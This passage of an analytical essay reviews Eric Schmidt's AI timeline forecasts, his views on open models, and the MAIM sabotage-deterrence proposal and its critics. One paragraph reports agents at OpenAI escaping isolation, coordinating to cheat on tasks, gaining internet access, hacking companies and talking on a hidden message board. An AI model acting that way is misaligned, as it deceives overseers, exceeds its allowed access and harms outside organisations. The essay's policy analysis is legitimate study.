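| July 2025 | Superintelligence within a decade | His own | July 2035 |
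| Dec 2025 | Self-improving AI in four years | Attributed to him | Dec 2029 |
| Dec 2025 | Superintelligence in two to five years | "Many" AI experts | Dec 2027 to Dec 2030 |
| March 2026 | Superintelligence in two to three years | Consensus | March 2028 to March 2029 |
| Oct 2026 | AGI in five to ten years | Unnamed experts | Oct 2031 to Oct 2036 |

The superintelligence dates that Schmidt reports have moved earlier, although AGI forecasters are often accused of keeping AGI the same distance away as the years pass. When he spoke in 2025, the forecast he reported was for superintelligence no later than April 2031. A year later, it was no later than March 2029. Schmidt wrote in his essay *The San Francisco Consensus* (December 11, 2025) that many experts expected superintelligence in two to five years. He listed this as one of three beliefs that most leading AI developers share, along with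 the beliefs that larger models will keep bringing rapid progress and that very capable AI will greatly benefit humanity.

Schmidt's AGI date has moved later, if InternetUA's account of the October 2026 interview is accurate. Five to ten years from then is later than both the range he gave in April 2025 and the San Francisco date for superintelligence, which is supposed to come after AGI. He may have been quoting more cautious experts, or the Ukrainian summary may have simplified what he said. According to an excerpt posted by Nikola, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, Schmidt said in an earlier talk at Harvard that AGI would come "in the next few years", while openly repeating the views of OpenAI's Sam Altman.

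In August 2025, four months after the Washington talk, Schmidt and the technology writer Selina Xu published an essay in the New York Times that called the timing of AGI uncertain. They argued that Silicon Valley was so fixed on AGI that it was neglecting uses for the AI it already had, and that China was paying more attention to these uses. The essay fits better with what Schmidt said in Paris than with the April talk, in which he gave a range only two years wide and called AI "underhyped". Few listeners would have concluded from that talk that the timing was uncertain, although the two don't strictly contradict each other, since someone can report that builders expect AGI by 2030 and also doubt that anyone knows the date.

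### Whether AI is already improving itself

Schmidt has used "recursive self-improvement" in two senses, and whether it has begun depends on which one he means. In April 2025 he said that AI was writing 10 to 20% of the code in the research programs of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that "that's called recursive self improvement". But at Harvard that December he said it was "not true today", because people still had to tell the systems to learn. The Harvard Crimson reported that he expected this to change within four years, but it quoted him saying only that "the belief is that this is coming".

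In March 2026 Schmidt said again that self-improving AI was "not happening yet". He had spent the previous week reviewing work on the subject and found that scientists did not agree on an approach. In laboratory tests, it worked only in limited demonstrations. He said that with true self-improvement, a person could tell the system, "Start. Now learn everything, discover things and tell me what you learned."

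By this stricter definition he was right in March, and the leading companies' own accounts support him. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and states, "We are not there yet". Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. That is a large change in how they work, but the amount of code is a poor measure of research progress because engineers can write a lot of code for a bad idea.

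In August 2026, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, said that AI was still far from full self-improvement but that companies were already using models to help design parts of other models, according to 鲍 in *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注*. Sekhon compared this to using steam engines to build the next generation of steam engines.

When AI helps with only some parts of research, the other parts limit how much faster the whole can go. If AI makes half of the work ten times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, a project takes 55% of its former time, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, the speed would only double. The sudden acceleration in Schmidt's story of a million agents would require AI to take over nearly every step, including choosing what to study and judging the results. This is one reason to doubt a rapid "takeoff".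 *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, by the futurist Naam (2026), takes the skeptical side on that subject.

Many forecasters nonetheless moved their dates closer that autumn. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes this largely to a report by METR, which evaluates AI systems. The safety researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. These changes are weak evidence, partly because the forecasters read the same reports and influence one another.

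Schmidt's dates sounded extreme to many people in April 2025, but others in the field now predict earlier ones. At the event where Sekhon spoke, Oriol Vinyals of DeepMind and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, both expected recursive self-improvement in 2027 or 2028, at least a year before the deadline Schmidt gave at Harvard. Researchers still disagree widely. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, asked two researchers how likely it is that an intelligence explosion before 2029 will produce AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50% and expects superintelligence in 2027. Ege Erdil put it at around 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

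## From dismissing AI danger to proposing deterrence

As Schmidt came to expect AGI sooner, he worried more about what it might do. In 2017 he treated an AI catastrophe as a question for philosophers. In 2025 he co-wrote a plan in which the United States and China would threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. He also changed his mind about open-weight models, and partly about whether the United States should try to win the AI race.

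### From a philosophical question to a call for limits

At the RSA security conference in San Francisco on February 15, 2017, Schmidt said he had been "proven completely wrong" about AI's promise. According to *Alphabet's Eric Schmidt* (Hackett, 2017), he had doubted while running Google that machine learning would scale or generalize beyond narrow tasks. He changed his mind because of a 2012 Google experiment in which a neural network learned to pick out cats in images from YouTube.

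He still dismissed talk of robot uprisings, saying such questions were important but "ones that we're not facing right now". This was consistent with his view that general AI was decades away. By 2025 he was giving much earlier dates, so his original reason for postponing these questions no longer applied.

Schmidt also staked his reputation on the prediction that the "real narrative" of the next five years would be progress on problems such as traffic accidents and medical diagnosis.

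He was wrong about roads, at least in the United States. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration counted about 37,800 deaths in 2016 and about 43,000 in 2021, a rise of 14%, and deaths per mile driven rose too. Riskier driving during the pandemic explains part of the increase, but self-driving cars were too rare by his February 2022 deadline to have made much difference anyway. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has since reported far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have.

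The half about diagnosis is too vague to score. In 2018 US regulators authorized the first AI system that could diagnose a disease, diabetic eye damage, without a doctor interpreting the image. By 2022 they had authorized hundreds of other AI devices, mostly for reading scans. But nobody measures how accurate diagnosis is across the country, so we can't tell how much patients gained.

By April 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Schmidt was much more worried. He told the Australian Financial Review that "things could be worse than people are saying". The reason he gave was that language models develop behavior "we don't understand" as they get bigger (Prakash, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause*). He feared a race to the bottom in which companies released products without knowing what they were doing. Even so, he wanted the industry to write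 its own rules first, because few people in government understood the technology.

The next year he told Gardels that someone should pull the plug when agents start to communicate in ways people cannot follow. He expected other AI systems to do most of the checking, since no human tester could think of every question to ask a new model. But he trusted the companies, saying "all that will be fine" as long as they were "well-run Western companies" with shareholders and the threat of lawsuits. He was more afraid of "evil people" who would misuse the technology.

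Events in 2026 undercut that confidence. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) recounts how agents at OpenAI got loose in May, coordinated to cheat on tasks and obtain internet access, and began hacking other companies in July. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. The investigators could later reconstruct much of what the agents were trying to do, so the agents were not using the secret language Schmidt had imagined, and a rule triggered by unreadable messages would have missed them.

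By December 2025 he had moved the limit to self-directed learning. At Harvard he said somebody would have to "raise their hand" and say AI had gone too far, according to The Harvard Crimson. He said that people must stay in charge, but that there was no agreement on where the danger point lies. He did not say who should have the power to stop a company that disagreed.

### Open models

Schmidt's worry about misuse made him wary of open-weight models. In 2024 he told Gardels that published models go straight to China, Russia, Iran, Belarus and North Korea. He considered this a bigger problem than China's access to chips. He said developers should build in safeguards that "evil people" could not remove. This is hard because anyone with a model's weights can retrain it.

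He also doubted that companies could afford to keep giving models away. In his Stanford talk, according to the Scraps from the Loft transcript, he said that his whole career had depended on people sharing software, but that the huge cost of training might end the practice. For example, he expected the third model from Mistral, a French company he had invested in, to be closed because the company needed revenue.

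It is unclear which model he would have counted as the third. Mistral has kept some models closed, but in December 2025 it published the weights of its flagship, Mistral Large 3, for anyone to use. His broader doubt has fared worse, since Chinese companies kept publishing models that were expensive to develop. A company can give a model away and still earn money by running it for customers, and wide use brings the company influence and engineers who know its tools.

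DeepSeek's success shifted Schmidt's concern from the dangers of open models to the risk of the United States losing the market for them. In the Washington Post in January 2025, he called for American investment in open-source AI (Nolan, 2025, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*). At Harvard that December, he urged the government and nonprofits to fund open models with "American values and human values", and said he saw "nothing but open-source leadership in China". In May 2026, IT之家 reported, he said he liked the United States having a real competitor but disliked China's promotion of open models, because they were largely outside the control of the United States or anyone else.

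An American open model would also be outside American control, because an Iranian laboratory could run it once the weights were published. Funding American models would help the United States compete for users and set the defaults, but it would not address the misuse that worried Schmidt in 2024. He could hold both views if he wanted developers to publish ordinary models and keep the most dangerous ones private. Someone would then have to decide which models were too dangerous to publish, and Chinese companies would have to comply.

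According to China Daily, Schmidt predicted in October 2026 that most countries would use Chinese models, citing their low cost and how quickly China puts AI to work. The forecast is too vague to score. It has no deadline, and "use" could mean anything from a few programmers downloading a model, which had already happened in most countries, to a government running its services on one.

The available figures show a clear rise in the use of Chinese open models, but not dominance. A study by MIT researchers and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, cited by The Harvard Crimson, found that the Chinese share of the open-model market was growing and the American share was shrinking. Chinese models accounted for about 17% of downloads in the year to August 2025, and American models for about 16%. Downloads are a rough measure of use, because automated systems may fetch the same model thousands of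 times. The figures also exclude closed models such as those behind ChatGPT.

Figures by country are a more direct test of his forecast. In January 2026 Microsoft estimated that DeepSeek had more than 40% of the chatbot market in Belarus, Cuba and Russia, where American services are restricted or unavailable. It was also unusually popular in parts of Africa, where a free service matters more, but its share was small in North America and most of Europe. If Schmidt meant that Chinese models would lead in most countries, that was still some way off. However, these estimates cover only one company's app, so they don't include products that local businesses build on Alibaba's Qwen.

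### Staying ahead, and the argument over a pause

For years Schmidt's strategy was simply to win the AI race with China. He told the Stanford audience that NSCAI's roughly 750-page report amounted to "we're ahead, we need to stay ahead" and a request for lots of money. In March 2023, when Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and others signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI, he opposed the pause because "it will simply benefit China".

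No pause took place, so Schmidt's claim cannot be scored. It was also at odds with his own estimate that October that China was a couple of years behind, since a six-month pause would then have cut the American lead by about a quarter. Epoch AI later measured an average gap of seven months, nearly all of which a pause could have erased, so his argument was stronger than he had reason to think. But it assumed that Chinese laboratories would have kept up their pace, although by his own account in 2024 they were building on Western models.

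Slowing down has since gained support inside the industry. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, whose company Schmidt partly owns, wrote that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. Ferguson (2026) quotes the line disapprovingly in *AIpocalypse Now*. Amodei also wanted to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, which partly answers Schmidt's objection.

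By 2024, Schmidt had begun to look for arrangements with China. He was taking part in unofficial talks there, which Kissinger had helped to start. He suggested a "no-surprise rule", under which a country about to train something completely new would have to tell the other. He compared it to the way nuclear powers track one another's missile launches so that nobody mistakes a test for an attack. He expected a treaty to be very difficult. He also guessed that the most powerful computers would eventually sit on army bases, behind barbed wire and machine guns.

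### How MAIM would work

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) came out in March 2025. Schmidt wrote it with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data. The paper opposed a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which a congressional commission had proposed a few months earlier. It argued that rivals would act before the United States could build a weapon capable of dominating them.

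Their alternative is mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. It starts from the claim that a rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival in either of two ways: the rival might control it and use it to dominate everyone else, or might lose control of it. Deterrence would then work in these steps:

1. Governments watch one another's leading AI projects, mainly through espionage.
2. One of them sees a rival making a bid for superintelligence. The clearest trigger is an "intelligence recursion", the authors' term for full recursive self-improvement.
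3. It sabotages the project, starting with covert interference in training runs. If that fails, it moves on to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centers or their power supply.
4. Because every government expects this response, none makes the attempt.

A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state would strike before its rival finishes the project. The MAIM threat is plausible because data centers are huge, hot and hard to hide underground, and because AI companies have weak security.

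"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes several ways to keep a clash from escalating. Governments would explain in advance which actions would provoke which responses, so that a cyberattack would not look like the start of a war. Companies would build data centers far from cities, and states would avoid fortifying them so heavily that only missiles could stop a project. Inspections would help distinguish a dangerous project from a data center that runs chatbots, and AI systems might carry them out without revealing anything else to the inspector. The plan needs data centers to stay vulnerable, which is hard to reconcile with the guarded army bases that Schmidt had predicted a year earlier.

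The threat of sabotage can't deter terrorists, who have no large data centers to lose, so the second part of the strategy is nonproliferation. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track nuclear material. Companies would protect the weights of dangerous models from theft and keep the models from helping users with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The third part, which would have fitted easily into NSCAI's report, is competitiveness. It includes adopting AI in the armed forces and making more chips in the United States, because a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply.

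*Superintelligence Strategy* rejected a moratorium because nobody could verify that rivals were obeying it. Schmidt had held this position since 2023, but he had given up hope that the United States could race to superintelligence and be safe once it got there.

### Objections and replies

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at his center, answered the critics in September 2025. Schmidt did not sign the reply, so its arguments are not necessarily his.

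MAIM fails if governments cannot see what their rivals are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that counting chips and data centers would miss advances in algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations, even though the US government had watched Chinese AI for years. A government might attack over a stockpile of chips meant for ordinary cloud computing, or overlook an important new method. Spying adds another risk, since an agent who can monitor a project can also steal from it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) also identifies states' ability to notice dangerous progress and stop it in time as a key assumption.

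In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond that most forecasts expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They add that poor visibility would make any race dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but under MAIM governments would attack based on what they think they see, so a misreading could do more harm. Inspections would help a great deal if both sides agreed to them before a crisis.

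A related problem is deciding when to act. Wildeford notes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has an obvious red line, a nuclear attack, and that AI development has nothing comparable. Delaney writes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a country could add computing power a little at a time, so that no single step justified an attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the political scientist Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, at different times in different fields.

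Hendrycks and Khoja answer that full recursion is a usable line and that deterrence can work without precise lines. The United States has never specified how bad a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, they say, and no rival seems eager to test the limit. But everyone would notice if the power grid failed, while outsiders might not notice if a company let its AI choose more of its own experiments. AI already writes much of the leading laboratories' code, and the move to full recursion could be gradual.

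Critics at RAND, a research organization that often advises the Pentagon, worried most about war. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) published their response, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, within days of the strategy's publication. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as arguing that a state loses its AI program whether it gives in or is attacked, so it has little to lose by continuing. Mazarr later added that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks, only the threat of missiles would remain.

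Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the aggressor is the state that seeks total dominance, not the one that sabotages it. They also say that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project, because the rival would have to spend time and money on defenses. They compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program. The comparison helps their critics, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with and China has hundreds.

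MAIM's defenders have a better answer on dispersed computing, at least for now. Delaney lists using hardened underground sites and spreading training across many places as ways to escape sabotage. AI Frontiers adds that at least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models, some at several sites. But the largest training runs still need enormous numbers of chips, and moving those chips underground or scattering them would slow a project. That answer will weaken if developers learn to train equally good models with fewer chips. Hendrycks and Khoja expect MAIM to last only "some years", until states can verify an agreement.

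Delaney estimated the probability of each step in the argument. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gave a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25% for the whole argument. By his definitions, the chance of the six-month delay alone is 42%, because it does not require the United States to back down. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show how someone can find each step likely and still doubt the conclusion.

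RAND researchers have since proposed nearly the opposite approach. Mazarr would have the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI and make their own systems hard to disable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience. Under MAIM, peace depends on each side being able to cripple the other's projects, which these plans aim to prevent. Resilience lowers the temptation to strike first, but it also removes a way to stop a reckless project.

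### What governments have done, and what Schmidt still wants

No government had publicly adopted MAIM by December 2026. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had presented it partly as a description of the existing situation, and on the public evidence that description was wrong. Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that neither the American nor the Chinese government seemed to be thinking in terms of MAIM. American officials assumed that they could stay ahead, and Chinese experts saw a gradual contest in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. Governments could be planning sabotage in secret, but such plans can't deter rivals who don't know about them.

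Official alarm has grown since then. *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026) reports that China's state security minister wrote in September 2026 that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. MAIM is supposed to arise from this kind of fear, but the minister's warning falls far short of a threat to attack data centers.

After proposing deterrence, Schmidt kept urging the United States to compete in open models and complaining that export controls on chips were starting to fail. But his goal has changed, and he now wants the United States to lead in chips, models and military AI without seizing sole control of superintelligence. In October 2026 he said that the rivalry was not zero-sum and that China was not an enemy, according to China Daily, a state newspaper with an interest in reporting those remarks.

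If governments adopted MAIM, it would first restrain whichever country was closest to superintelligence. In December 2025, Schmidt said that China was focusing less on superintelligence than the United States was. On that view, the first targets for sabotage would be American data centers, the kind his company, Bolt, plans to build.
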